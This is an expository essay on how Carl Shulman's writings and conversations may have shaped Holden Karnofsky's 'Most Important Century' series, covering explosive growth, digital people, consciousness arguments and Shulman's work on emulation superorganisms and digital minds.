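# Carl Shulman's influence on Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" series

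## What the series argues and what Karnofsky credits to Shulman

Holden Karnofsky's "most important century" series, published in 2021 on his blog, Cold Takes, argues that the twenty-first century could be the most important in human history. Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and was co-CEO of Open Philanthropy when he wrote the series. He claimed almost none of the ideas as his own. The first source he names is Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about artificial intelligence and the long-run future.

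According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*, Shulman began publishing in December 2006 on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog. He began posting on the forum LessWrong and publishing formal papers in 2009, and started posting on his own blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, in March 2012. In early 2012 he was also director of careers research at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good.

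### The argument in four steps

Karnofsky collected the posts in a single Cold Takes volume, *The Most Important Century*. He first argues that humans or their successors will probably be able to settle the galaxy eventually, and that no other species seems to have done it yet. If both are true, anyone alive today lives very near the start of the galaxy's inhabited history. Expecting the expansion to begin in 100,000 years instead of this century hardly changes that, since the difference would be less than one pixel on a timeline of the galaxy. However, Karnofsky puts the combined probability of the reasons the expansion might never happen at more than 50%.

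The second step is meant to show how "eventually" could become "soon". If people could copy minds, more output would pay for more minds, those minds would have more ideas, and the ideas would raise output again. Karnofsky introduces this loop with an imaginary copying machine and then turns to *digital people*, his term for computer-based minds with human-level abilities and moral standing. His main example is simulated human brains.

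AI enters the argument at the third step, because it could either do the work of the copied minds or quickly lead to them. Karnofsky calls the relevant kind of AI PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA could do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. In 2021, he estimated the chance of developing roughly this kind of AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

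In the last step of the argument, Karnofsky thinks that a digital society could reach *lock-in*, a state in which key features, such as who rules or which ideology dominates, stay fixed indefinitely, perhaps for billions of years. Societies have changed until now partly because rulers died, generations replaced one another, and governments saw only a fraction of what went on under them. Digital people need not age, and whoever runs the server can monitor and control everything on it.

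If such AI arrives, he also sees at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he sees at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build a stable civilization across the galaxy. Multiplying these by the two-in-three figure gives about one in three for the first outcome and one in six for the second, close to the 15–30% he quotes as his overall estimate. The first outcome matches a weaker sense of "most important century", in which this century is humans' last chance to shape what comes after them. The second matches a stronger sense, in which this is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy.

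Karnofsky later wrote that he saw full automation as the weakest point in the series, because if AI could do 99% of the work of research, the remaining 1% might still limit its pace. He also saw lock-in as a weak point and called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy", though he thought most of the argument would hold without it.

### Credits for particular points

Four kinds of evidence bear on where these claims came from. The strongest is a credit for a specific point, because Karnofsky ties Shulman's name to one identifiable claim. A general acknowledgement is broader but doesn't specify which claims it applies to. A link from the series to a discussion in which Shulman took part is weaker still. The weakest is an *earlier parallel*, a passage by Shulman that predates the series and makes a similar claim, without proof that Karnofsky took the claim from it. People who read the same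 authors and talk to the same friends will make similar claims whether or not one borrows from the other.

Karnofsky rarely credits Shulman for specific points, and outside the acknowledgements he names him in only two footnotes. One is in "All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild", the first post of the main argument, where he thanks Shulman for a point about aliens who might be hiding from us.

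The other comes near the end, in "How To Make The Best Of The Most Important Century?", where Karnofsky describes rival groups with very advanced technology racing to multiply and spread. He thinks such a race would risk leaving much of the galaxy in a bad state, and he cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* for the long-run version of this worry. He also cites a September 2012 post on Shulman's blog, in which Shulman argues that this kind of competition is unlikely to eliminate "nice things" altogether. The footnote shows that Karnofsky thought the post worth weighing against Bostrom's essay, but it does not make Shulman the source of any claim in the main text.

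Neither footnote directly supports any of the four main steps. The aliens point answers an objection to the first step, and the 2012 post eases a fear connected with the last. Karnofsky credits other people for individual points too. Two notes before he thanks Shulman, he thanks David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, for observing that it would itself be a "wild" view to hold that nobody can ever upload a mind. He also says that Hanson's book *Age of Em* inspired much of the post on digital people. It seems fair to infer that Karnofsky usually named the source of an idea when he could remember a single one, and that he had no single source in mind for the main steps.

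A separate Cold Takes reading list, *Key sources for the "most important century" series*, is weak evidence for the same conclusion because it includes no work by Shulman. It lists Bostrom's 2004 essay but not the Shulman post from the same footnote. However, Karnofsky made the list for readers who want to go deeper, so it is a poor record of his influences. It also omits two essays, on whether we live at the most influential time in history, that he calls key pieces in the series itself.

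### The general acknowledgement

Karnofsky gives much broader credit in the acknowledgements to Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, the page that introduces the posts. He writes that he has "few-to-no claims to originality" and that the "vast bulk" of the series came from two sources.

One source Karnofsky credits is years of discussion, particularly in the effective altruism and rationalist communities, which overlap and focus respectively on doing good effectively and reasoning well. He finds it hard to trace specific ideas from these discussions to specific people. But he says he knows that "a huge amount" of his thinking comes "at least proximately" from Shulman, from Dario Amodei, who went on to lead the AI company Anthropic, and from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He adds that the work of Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the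 dangers of AI, was very influential in general.

The other source is a set of long reports by Open Philanthropy's researchers. Karnofsky singles out Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, then names Nick Beckstead, Joe Carlsmith and Roodman. He says he also drew heavily on reports by Katja Grace and Luke Muehlhauser.

Karnofsky credits a large contribution to Shulman, Amodei and Christiano together, but does not say how much came from each of them or who contributed to which topic. Amodei and Christiano both worked on machine learning, so one might guess that the material on how to build and train AI owes more to them and the material on the far future owes more to Shulman. The order of the names may also be a weak clue. Almost every other list in the acknowledgements is alphabetical by surname, including the ten people he thanks for reading drafts, but "Shulman, Amodei, Christiano" is not. Perhaps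 Karnofsky put the largest contributor first, though he does not say so.

The word "proximately" limits Karnofsky's acknowledgement to the people from whom ideas reached him directly, who may have got them from someone else. He says he has not engaged much directly with the works of earlier futurists and transhumanists (people who hope to use technology to go beyond human limits), but that they influenced the people and communities he learned from. The acknowledgement therefore leaves open whether Shulman invented an idea, improved it, or passed it on unchanged.

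Hanson introduced Shulman as a new co-blogger on Overcoming Bias in October 2012, according to Timelines Wiki, and Karnofsky read Hanson's book himself. Karnofsky could therefore have got an idea of Hanson's from the book, through Shulman, or both. Finding a claim from the series in Shulman's earlier writing doesn't show that it began with Shulman, since he may have taken it from an older source.

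Shulman may have made a point to Karnofsky in person even if nothing in his published work parallels it. The debt Karnofsky describes comes from conversation, which leaves few traces. Shulman apparently also keeps a folder of hundreds of unpublished draft posts, full of ideas and citations.

### How the ideas reached Karnofsky

Karnofsky writes on Cold Takes that he was sceptical for many years, mainly because claims about living at so special a time sounded too wild to trust. Then, "several years ago", he and some colleagues began to suspect that the "most important century" hypothesis was true. They had only vague versions of the arguments, "mostly or perhaps entirely picked up from other people", and the passage links to the acknowledgements. They could not state the case sharply enough for AI researchers or economists to attack it. On many factual points they relied on their impression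 of what people who had thought a lot about the topic believed.

Because of that difficulty, Open Philanthropy's staff wrote the reports to turn the vague case into one that outsiders could criticise, and the organisation then paid for external reviews. The two sources in the acknowledgements therefore belong to different stages. The hypothesis came from the discussions, and staff then tested it in the reports, which also provided most of the numbers. If Shulman's influence was as large as Karnofsky suggests, he probably had most of it in the first stage, by shaping which possibilities seemed worth investigating.

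Part of that influence may have come from trust. In the post on full automation, Karnofsky says that he had reached some key conclusions before doing "all the homework". He had talked with many people and formed views on how well informed they were and how much sense they made. For this he links to an earlier Open Philanthropy post on its views about advanced AI. Someone whose judgement he rated highly could change his views substantially without giving him a single quotable argument, and that influence would not appear in a footnote.

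There is outside evidence that Karnofsky and Shulman were part of the same debate before the series. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, which the philosopher William MacAskill published in September 2019, opens with a list of eight people who influenced it, ending with "especially" Karnofsky and Shulman. MacAskill repeated the credit in the later academic version. He was arguing against the view that Karnofsky would defend two years later, so he had no reason to give that view a distinguished history. This makes the credit useful evidence, but it does not show which of the two men influenced the other.

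### Is it too unlikely that this century is special?

That debate supplied the objection that Karnofsky says came close to capturing his own biggest past hesitation. There are a great many centuries, and only one can be the most important. Humans have existed for somewhere between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on the definition, which makes 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, the total doubles, and a century picked at random has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky also talks of civilizations that last for billions of years. That would mean tens of millions of centuries and a chance below 1 in 10 million, which makes an estimate of 15–30% look absurd.

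MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, made a version of this case. He noted that many people who care most about the long-run future also put more than 10% probability, and often more than 30%, on the idea that we live at its most influential moment. He took the phrase "hinge of history" from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who had written that we live during it, so the broad thesis of the series has at least one precursor outside Karnofsky's circle. MacAskill used "influential" more narrowly than Karnofsky uses "important", to mean how much good a person can do by spending resources directly at a given time rather than investing them. The practical question was whether to spend or save. At 5% a year, a dollar grows to about $17,000 in two centuries, as the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the later article points out, so saving looks much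 better if later opportunities are as good as today's.

The reply that interests Karnofsky is that we know roughly where our century falls in the sequence, so we shouldn't treat it as a random draw, as the calculation above does. If billions of years lie ahead, we are among the very first humans. There is also reason to think that decisive moments come early. While a species lives on one planet, a single disaster can wipe it out, and a few decisions can set its direction. It is much harder to end or redirect once it has spread over many star systems.

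Suppose, then, that the decisive event is the launch of a galaxy-wide civilization and that it will happen within the next 100,000 years. That is 1,000 centuries, so each has on average a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing it. Karnofsky gets the same figure from a weaker assumption, a 10% chance of a launch within the next 100 centuries (0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.001). The number of centuries afterwards no longer affects the answer. Knowing that we are early raises the estimate by a factor of at least 10,000.

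Karnofsky acknowledges that this does not raise the probability to 15–30%, and he puts the remaining gap at about a hundredfold. To close it, he needs evidence about this century in particular. He notes that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and that AI research is only some decades old. In one report, Davidson forecasts AI from little more than how long people have been trying to build it and how much effort they have put in. His best guess is a 20% chance of human-level general AI by 2100. Replacing two-thirds with 20% in Karnofsky's chain of estimates gives 10% for the handover and 5% for the stable civilization, which are lower than his figures but not absurd.

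The argument from earliness has a weakness, because if early centuries matter most, the first farmers or the first humans should have mattered more than we do. Karnofsky answers that their actions did affect the far future, but in chaotic ways that nobody could have predicted, and that for most of the past there were few people and little technological progress that built on itself. This helps with the objection about the distant past, but less with another argument that *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2022) makes alongside the one from low prior probability. That argument is that people's ability to influence events has grown over time, so we should expect later people to have more of it than we have. Whether the trend continues depends on whether something like lock-in closes off later opportunities, which Karnofsky himself thought was an underdeveloped part of the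 series.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen also attacks the low starting probability itself in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022). He traces it to the premise that we should reason as if we were randomly drawn from our reference class, meaning all observers relevantly like us. He criticises both of MacAskill's arguments and finds unresolved ambiguities in MacAskill's definition of influence.

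Karnofsky notes that the comments under MacAskill's original essay and a reply to MacAskill by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris also emphasise the reply from earliness, and he does not claim to have discovered it. Shlegeris's piece, which the series lists as "Response to Hinge", is *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, published in November 2020. At the top, Shlegeris thanks Claire Zabel, Damon Binder and Shulman "for suggesting some of the main arguments here". Binder also read drafts of Karnofsky's series. Shlegeris does not say who suggested what, so the point about being early may have come from Shulman, Zabel, Binder or Shlegeris himself.

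## Explosive growth from copied minds

Much of Karnofsky's evidence about this century in particular is economic. He argues that a technology for copying minds, or AI that does the same work, could bring *explosive growth*, or growth far above anything in history. Tom Davidson's growth report for Open Philanthropy defines it as growth in the world economy of more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate.

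### The Duplicator

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky explains the mechanism with a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies whoever steps into it. The copies are adults with the original's skills and memories, and each costs something to make. They would immediately ease shortages of hard-to-replace people. Copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna, for instance, could run the experiments she has no time for. But Karnofsky expects the larger effect to come from population growth.

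In standard growth models, output depends on labour, capital (machines, energy and so on) and productivity, which is how much a given amount of labour and capital produces. People supply labour and have ideas that raise productivity. In a poor farming society, a better plough produces more food, which lets families raise more children, and those children grow up to have ideas of their own. Each round starts with more people than the last, so the growth rate itself can rise. However, new ideas may get harder to find, and the population would then have to grow fast enough to make up for that.

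The loop broke with the demographic transition, which Davidson dates to about 1880. As people got richer they had fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra people. Growth stopped accelerating, and income per head in the leading economies has risen by about 2% a year since. Raising a child takes years of the parents' time, and money can do little to shorten a childhood. A Duplicator's copies would need only resources and could start work at once, so more output would again lead to more people.

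Karnofsky's worked example starts with 100 people who make one unit each. Every 10 units pay for one more copy, and new ideas raise productivity by 5% a year. In the first year the group makes 100 units and therefore 10 copies. In the second, 110 people make 1.05 units each, or 115.5 in total, which pays for 11.55 copies. Continuing at 5% gives these figures:

| Year | People | Units per person | Total output | Copies made |
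|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 110 | 1.05 | 115.5 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 121.6 | 1.103 | 134.0 | 13.4 |
| 4 | 135.0 | 1.158 | 156.2 | 15.6 |
| 5 | 150.6 | 1.216 | 183.0 | 18.3 |

Output grows by 15.5% between the first two years and by 17.2% between the last two. Without copying, the same 100 people would make only 121.6 units in year five, and growth would stay at 5%.

A fixed 5% leaves out part of the loop, because more people should also have more ideas. If every 100 people add 5% to productivity each year, 110 people add 5.5%, and so on. Output in year ten is then 607 units instead of 439, and annual growth has passed Davidson's 30% threshold. The example illustrates the mechanism but is not a forecast, because it ignores limits on raw materials and assumes that ideas never get harder to find.

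PASTA, Karnofsky's term for AI that automates science, would create the same feedback loop. More output would pay for more AI systems instead of more people, and those systems would come up with the ideas that raise output further.

### Why present growth cannot last

*The Duplicator* shows how growth could speed up. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky argues that growth can't stay at a few percent a year for long by historical standards, although it has done so for generations and most people expect it to continue. At 2% a year, the economy doubles every 35 years. In 8,200 years it would double about 234 times and reach roughly 3×10^70 times its present size.

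He then estimates the number of atoms in the galaxy. A high estimate of the Milky Way's mass is 4.5 trillion suns, each about 2×10^30 kg. Dividing by the mass of a hydrogen atom, 1.67×10^-27 kg, gives 5.4×10^69 atoms. Hydrogen is the lightest element, so the true number should be lower. Nobody could leave the galaxy in 8,200 years without travelling faster than light, so each atom would have to support more than five economies the size of today's.

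Some readers objected that creativity might keep improving life without using more materials. Karnofsky answered them in a follow-up post, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. In the original post, he concedes that such an economy is imaginable, but only after human life changes more radically than it ever has.

The calculation sets an outer limit but reveals little about this century, because growth could continue at 2% for another thousand years without coming near that limit. Karnofsky concludes from it that steady growth is temporary and could end in stagnation, collapse or an explosion. An explosion would reach the limit much sooner, within about 250 years if the economy doubled every year and about 20 years if it doubled every month. To argue that an explosion is a serious possibility, he needs the feedback loop and the historical record.

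### The sources Karnofsky cites

Karnofsky presents the atoms calculation as his version of an analysis on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. Timelines Wiki lists posts by Shulman on that blog, but none of them appears to be about limits to growth.

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky recommends three blog posts about the loop: Scott Alexander's "The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled", published on Slate Star Codex in 2019, and posts by Roodman and Davidson, each introducing a long technical report.

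Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a curve to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The larger the economy had become, the faster it had doubled, and a curve with that property reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman's best estimate of that date was 2047, give or take 16 years. He did not believe that output could become infinite, and took the result as a sign that the system is unstable. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth peaked in 1968.

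Roodman says that Michael Kremer's 1993 work and a 2000 paper by Hanson influenced him, and that Kremer had built on the work of the demographer Ronald Lee. The link between population, ideas and growth was therefore in the academic literature well before Shulman began publishing.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned whether the historical data fit the loop. The main alternative is a series of separate "growth modes", such as farming and industry, each with its own pace. Roodman's own test partly supports this view. When he fitted his model only to earlier data, it underestimated nineteenth-century growth, which suggests that industrialisation was a real break. In the Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky replies that growth modes could also lead to an explosion. Hanson's paper had extrapolated them to a possible new mode in which the economy doubles every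 two weeks or less. Karnofsky admits that his case would be somewhat weaker without the smooth acceleration, though the theoretical models would still support it.

Those models come mainly from Davidson's report. Davidson found that growth models usually predict an explosion once AI can replace human labour very effectively, and he called explosive growth this century "plausible but far from certain". The economists in the survey he cites expected much slower growth. All of them thought it 90% likely that income per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100, though nobody had asked them about advanced AI.

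Shulman appears in this report only as a reviewer. Davidson thanks Karnofsky for prompting the investigation and names Shulman among six people who reviewed drafts in depth, but does not say what Shulman changed.

### What Shulman had written

The closest earlier parallel is *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, which Shulman posted on Overcoming Bias in November 2008. He was responding to Hanson about what would happen after the first *whole brain emulation*, a working software copy of a particular human brain. Shulman imagines a project whose emulations have become cheaper to run than outside engineers are to hire. The project copies its own engineers and sets them to improve the emulation software. Better software lets the same computers run more copies, which then improve the software further. Only thousands of people would have built the prototype, but the project could run many millions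 of copies if a government lent it the country's server farms. Progress would then depend on the supply of computers rather than experts.

Shulman expresses this as a short equation. Let *s* be the researcher-years spent on the design so far, *h* the amount of hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then *s* grows at the rate *h* × *e*, and *e* depends on *s*. If *e* rises in exact proportion to *s*, then *s* doubles at regular intervals. If *e* rises more slowly, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if it rises faster, each takes less time. Steady growth requires that exact proportion, and Shulman expected that a tenfold increase in hardware could make it explosive. Davidson describes a similar fragility in economists' models, where growth usually stays exponential only if some parameter has exactly the right value.

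Two years later, Shulman and the futurist Anders Sandberg wrote a conference paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), about what happens if software is the main obstacle to human-level AI. They start from a common argument that cheap hardware will lead to human-level AI before 2060, which assumes that the software would follow within about two decades. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their talk, Sandberg points out that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without an equally radical improvement in AI.

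If the software arrives late, computers will have become cheaper in the meantime. Suppose their price halves every two years and the software comes 20 years after an affordable machine could have run it. The money that would once have paid for one AI then pays for about 1,000. Sandberg calls this surplus a "hardware overhang", and it would let many copies start work at once. If the software arrives early, the first AI will probably need one of the largest computers available. That would leave little capacity for copies, and the growth of hardware would limit progress. Shulman and Sandberg therefore expected an early transition to be gradual and a late one to be sudden.

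Both pieces share Karnofsky's central mechanism, in which many copies of software minds speed up research. The 2008 post also has a feedback loop, and Shulman describes emulations selling music, games and books to pay for further research. But the post is about how one project could race ahead, and it treats hardware as fixed in the short run. The 2010 argument is about a jump from existing computers. In Karnofsky's version, the whole economy grows and keeps paying for more minds. Neither of Shulman's pieces uses the long history of economic growth or the demographic transition.

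Sandberg's summary also contains a reason to doubt the loop. He writes that 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten, because some insights and experiments depend on earlier ones. Copied researchers would face the same problem unless they also ran faster than people, so doubling their number might produce far fewer than twice as many ideas.

Shulman's other early writing adds less. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) considers cheaply copied emulations that could replace human labour in almost every economic niche, but is mainly about cooperation among related copies. In a 2012 post on Reflective Disequilibrium, Shulman mentions that AI might allow "much larger and smarter sapient populations", then asks what humanity could achieve if technology stayed roughly where it was.

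Little of the growth claim can be traced to Shulman from the published evidence. Karnofsky cites other people for the loop, the historical data and the atoms calculation, and neither of the footnotes that name Shulman concerns growth. The idea that copied researchers would drive growth is the part of the claim most like Shulman's work, but Hanson is an equally plausible source for it. Shulman could still have persuaded Karnofsky in conversation that the idea deserved serious study. They had certainly talked at length by then, since Timelines Wiki lists an August 2013 discussion about the indirect effects of doing good that both took part in.

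### The last 1% of tasks

Karnofsky worried about the last 1% of tasks because they could limit how much AI speeds up research. If a project takes 100 weeks and AI reduces 99 of them to nothing, the remaining week prevents the project from ever going more than 100 times faster, however good the AI becomes. A single hundredfold gain would be enormous, but the loop needs gains that keep building on one another. The limit is much lower if the remaining work is a long experiment or a wait for regulatory approval.

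In *Weak point in "most important century": full automation*, Karnofsky accepts that the series' argument depends on extreme automation and that he hasn't shown how to achieve it. He replies that automation need not cover the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to develop ever more efficient computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that build more computers where energy and metal are abundant. Those industries could supply one another, so energy, materials and computing power could all grow explosively even if people still cut hair and taught school.

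This makes the task smaller but not necessarily easy. A robot factory that depends on one component only humans can make still has a bottleneck. Mines and factories also have to be tested in the physical world, which takes time. Karnofsky admits that relying partly on other people's judgement here is less satisfying than a detailed account of what AI could automate.

Shulman gave a fuller account in podcast interviews from 2023 onwards, discussing AI taking over AI research, successive doublings in the number of AI researchers, and how quickly robots from existing factories could take over the economy. This account closely resembles Karnofsky's reply, but the interviews came about two years after the series, so they can't show where Karnofsky got the idea.

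## Digital people

Karnofsky thinks a real technology could have the same effects as the imaginary Duplicator. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, he asks readers to picture a computer simulation of a particular person in a virtual environment. The simulated person would react to virtual hunger, virtual weather or a virtual inbox just as the original would. Such a person could hold a remote job, join video calls with biological humans or control a robot.

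### The definition

The concept covers more than simulated humans, though they are the easiest case to imagine. In the companion *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky writes that most of his claims hold for roughly any digital entity that has moral value and human rights, as other people do, and can deal with its surroundings at least as skilfully and inventively as people today.

A mind upload (also called a whole brain emulation) is therefore one kind of digital person, if Karnofsky is right that accurate simulations would be conscious. A mind that engineers design from scratch could be another. An AI that can do any job but has no moral standing is not a digital person. PASTA could be such an AI, because Karnofsky defines it only by the work it can do.

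In a footnote, he considers a future with very capable AIs that don't matter morally and conscious digital beings that have few skills. He thinks most of his conclusions would still hold, and that one could loosely treat teams that combine the two as digital people.

Karnofsky chose the wider term "digital people" because he didn't want readers to think that such a future requires copying human brains. He thinks it reasonably likely that digital people will differ greatly from today's humans by the time they are possible, or soon after.

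The wider term also makes the argument less dependent on neuroscience. Karnofsky sees no good way to predict when scientists will understand the brain well enough to simulate it, and he expects gaining that understanding to be harder than getting the computing power. One report he cites gives a best guess of 10^15 operations per second for matching a brain, about ten times what a $10,000 computer could do when he wrote. Its high-end estimate is ten million times larger, which would have cost about $1 trillion. He still thinks digital people could arrive within decades, mainly because advanced AI might do the missing research.

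### What copying, speed and control make possible

Digital people might run thousands or even millions of times faster than biological humans. At a thousand times human speed, they would experience about 2.7 years in one calendar day. They could also run slowly to save money. If one team on a project fell behind, its members could speed up so that every part was ready on time.

Because digital people could be copied and run at different speeds, they could make temporary copies of themselves. A copy could finish a task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life in which it runs so slowly that it uses little computing power. Someone who wanted to learn a skill could make hundreds of copies, let them try different methods, keep only the most successful one and copy it many times.

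Temporary copying may look like a bad deal for the copies. In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Karnofsky describes someone who orders a copy to help with a deadline, goes to sleep and wakes up as the copy. The original explains by video call that the copy will write half of a report, have dinner with friends and go to bed, and that the person's life will continue the next morning without the copy's memories of that day. The copy suspects that this is death, but the original compares it to an ordinary night's sleep. A copy who still objects can retire to a slower community or stay on at full speed as something like an identical twin, in which case neither of them is allowed to make a temporary copy again.

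Karnofsky expects copying to change social science too. To find out whether meditation helps, researchers today must compare people who differ in many other ways, or recruit large groups and hope the differences average out. A digital person could make a copy that meditates for several years at high speed, then see how the copy turned out. Because the two start identical, far fewer things could explain a difference between them. Researchers would still need many pairs, since one pair shows only what meditation did for one person. They could also pay New Yorkers to make copies that move to Chicago. People could test themselves for prejudice by having copies hear the same argument from speakers of different apparent race or gender.

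The features that make such experiments easy also make abuse easy. If server owners could run whatever they liked, they could copy people without limit, force them to work, or publish them for others to mistreat. But a virtual environment could also make hunger, disease and physical violence impossible. Karnofsky concludes that a world of digital people would need effective protection of basic rights.

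In his example of a fairly good outcome, every new digital person starts with a prepaid contract that keeps them running until, say, 100 years after the birth of the biological original. The server's owner can't significantly change their surroundings without their consent, and must stop running anyone who asks to stop existing. Digital people may copy themselves only if they can give each copy similar guarantees, and the copies owe their creators nothing. Without such protections, a ruler could program the environment to undo any change of government, and this possibility is central to Karnofsky's argument about lock-in.

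### Two arguments for consciousness

Rights for digital people make the most sense if digital people can suffer. Karnofsky believes sufficiently accurate simulations of humans would be conscious, and he gives two main arguments for this.

In one argument, Karnofsky imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with electronic devices that receive and send the same signals. The first replacement would not change the person's behaviour. Karnofsky argues that the person would not notice anything either, because noticing could lead to a remark, which would be a change in behaviour. The same reasoning applies to each further replacement until the whole brain is electronic. If the devices were then taken out of the head and fed similar signals directly, the result would be a digital copy of the person, who would at no point have noticed their experience fading.

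In the other argument, Karnofsky imagines talking to an exact digital copy of himself. The copy insists that it is conscious, even after learning that it is a simulation, just as he would. It reaches this belief by the same reasoning from the same facts as he does, so he sees no rational basis for thinking the copy is wrong.

Both arguments rely on Karnofsky's stated premise that consciousness, whatever it is, causes people to say they are conscious. Someone who denies this can hold that experience fades as the neurons disappear, even while the person sincerely reports that nothing has changed. On that view, an accurate simulation would produce the copy's protests whether or not the copy was conscious.

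Karnofsky expected his view to be fairly common among philosophers of mind. He cites a survey in which 56.5% of philosophers endorsed physicalism, roughly the view that the mind is entirely physical. He acknowledges that the step from physicalism to conscious software rests on his own impression of the field.

Karnofsky points to longer treatments in David Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* and *The Conscious Mind*, and in Yudkowsky's *Zombies Redacted*, which he considers closer to his own argument. Chalmers's *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from the Singularity paper, also describes moving to a nonbiological mind by replacing parts of the brain over time. Shulman was one of several people who commented on the Singularity paper, but Karnofsky does not credit him with either argument.

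Much of the series would still hold if both arguments failed. Digital people who weren't conscious could still do research, spread through space, and be numerous and productive enough to determine the long-run future of biological humans. Karnofsky thinks the stakes would still be quite high, though lower because the digital people's own lives might not matter.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman also set consciousness aside in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, since emulations could do human work whether or not they had mental states. He argues that competition would favour *superorganisms*, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He had presented the argument in January 2010 at an Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, where he applied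 it to intelligent software in general.

A company could save an emulation's state when it is rested and concentrating well, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards, so that none of its workers would ever be tired or bored. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

He expected experiments to bring more important gains. The company could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate drugs or brain surgery, which would harm most of the copies but might improve a few.

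An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape deletion, while a member of a superorganism would accept it and free the hardware for a better worker. In an unregulated market, employers would keep adding copies until wages barely covered the cost of running one. Even a modest productivity advantage could then let superorganisms outbid everyone else for computers, and self-concerned emulations could no longer afford to exist. Shulman thought an economy of emulations might double within weeks, so countries that banned the practice might fall behind those that allowed it.

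He extends the point to war. If a country could destroy its enemy by striking first but would lose 90% of its inhabitants to retaliation, each self-concerned inhabitant would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could rebuild its population from saved copies, so the threat of retaliation would deter it much less.

Shulman gives several reasons why a copy might accept deletion. Some people agree with Parfit that psychological continuity matters more than personal identity, and another copy can provide that continuity. When a survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a body and builds an identical one elsewhere, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. On such views, deleting an emulation and restarting it from the previous night's backup might be no worse than waking with no memory of a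 night of drinking. Shulman credits that view to a 1994 essay by Hanson.

Other emulations might put a cause above their own survival, as some soldiers do. Even a selfish emulation has a reason to promote loyalty among its copies. If it cares equally about two future copies of itself, it will want them to care equally about each other.

Copies with the same values would also find it easier to coordinate. Testers could examine one emulation exhaustively, make as many copies as they needed and delete each one before experience changed its loyalties. Two hostile states could then enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams. Regularly restoring the inspectors to an earlier saved version would erase any military secrets they had learned.

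In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubted that all this required shared values. He argued that property rights, contracts and trade could cheaply provide most of the same gains. For example, before making a copy, an emulation could agree that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for its upkeep. Hanson also thought that constantly restarting from one template would slow innovation, because there may be no easy way to merge what copies learn in different jobs.

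Karnofsky's explanation of why copies would cooperate overlaps with both Shulman's and Hanson's. In a footnote to the digital people post, he suggests that a copy might take part in an experiment because it shares the goal, because it expects a comfortable retirement in return, or because it regards itself and the original as the same person. Shulman also appeals to shared goals and to identification with other copies, while the expected retirement fits better with Hanson's contracts.

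Karnofsky's argument requires much less cooperation from copies than Shulman predicts. Karnofsky notes that people could examine their own state of mind to judge whether a copy would agree, and that everyone could learn from a small number of volunteers. Shulman argues that competition could make self-sacrificing copies the majority, even if most of the first emulations would have refused.

### "Sharing the World with Digital Minds"

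Ten years later, Shulman considered what humans would owe such minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) assume that suitably designed AI could be conscious. Their "digital minds" range from insect-like programs to superintelligences, so the category is wider than Karnofsky's digital people. Timelines Wiki dates the first version of the paper to October 2020, under the title "Sharing the World with Utility Monsters".

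The original title refers to the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about beings that gain far more from resources than everyone else loses by giving them up. Shulman and Bostrom prefer the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing, and they describe nine ways digital minds could become one.

The most basic factor is fast reproduction, which could fit centuries of human population growth into a fraction of a lifetime. Digital minds could also need far fewer resources to live well, because they would not need housing or medicine, and virtual goods take little to produce. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as many years of life.

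Designers might also make digital minds capable of more intense pleasure, since these minds would not have to inherit animals' imbalance between pain and pleasure. Natural selection would favor pain that is stronger than pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end all of an animal's chances to reproduce, and no single meal offers a comparable gain.

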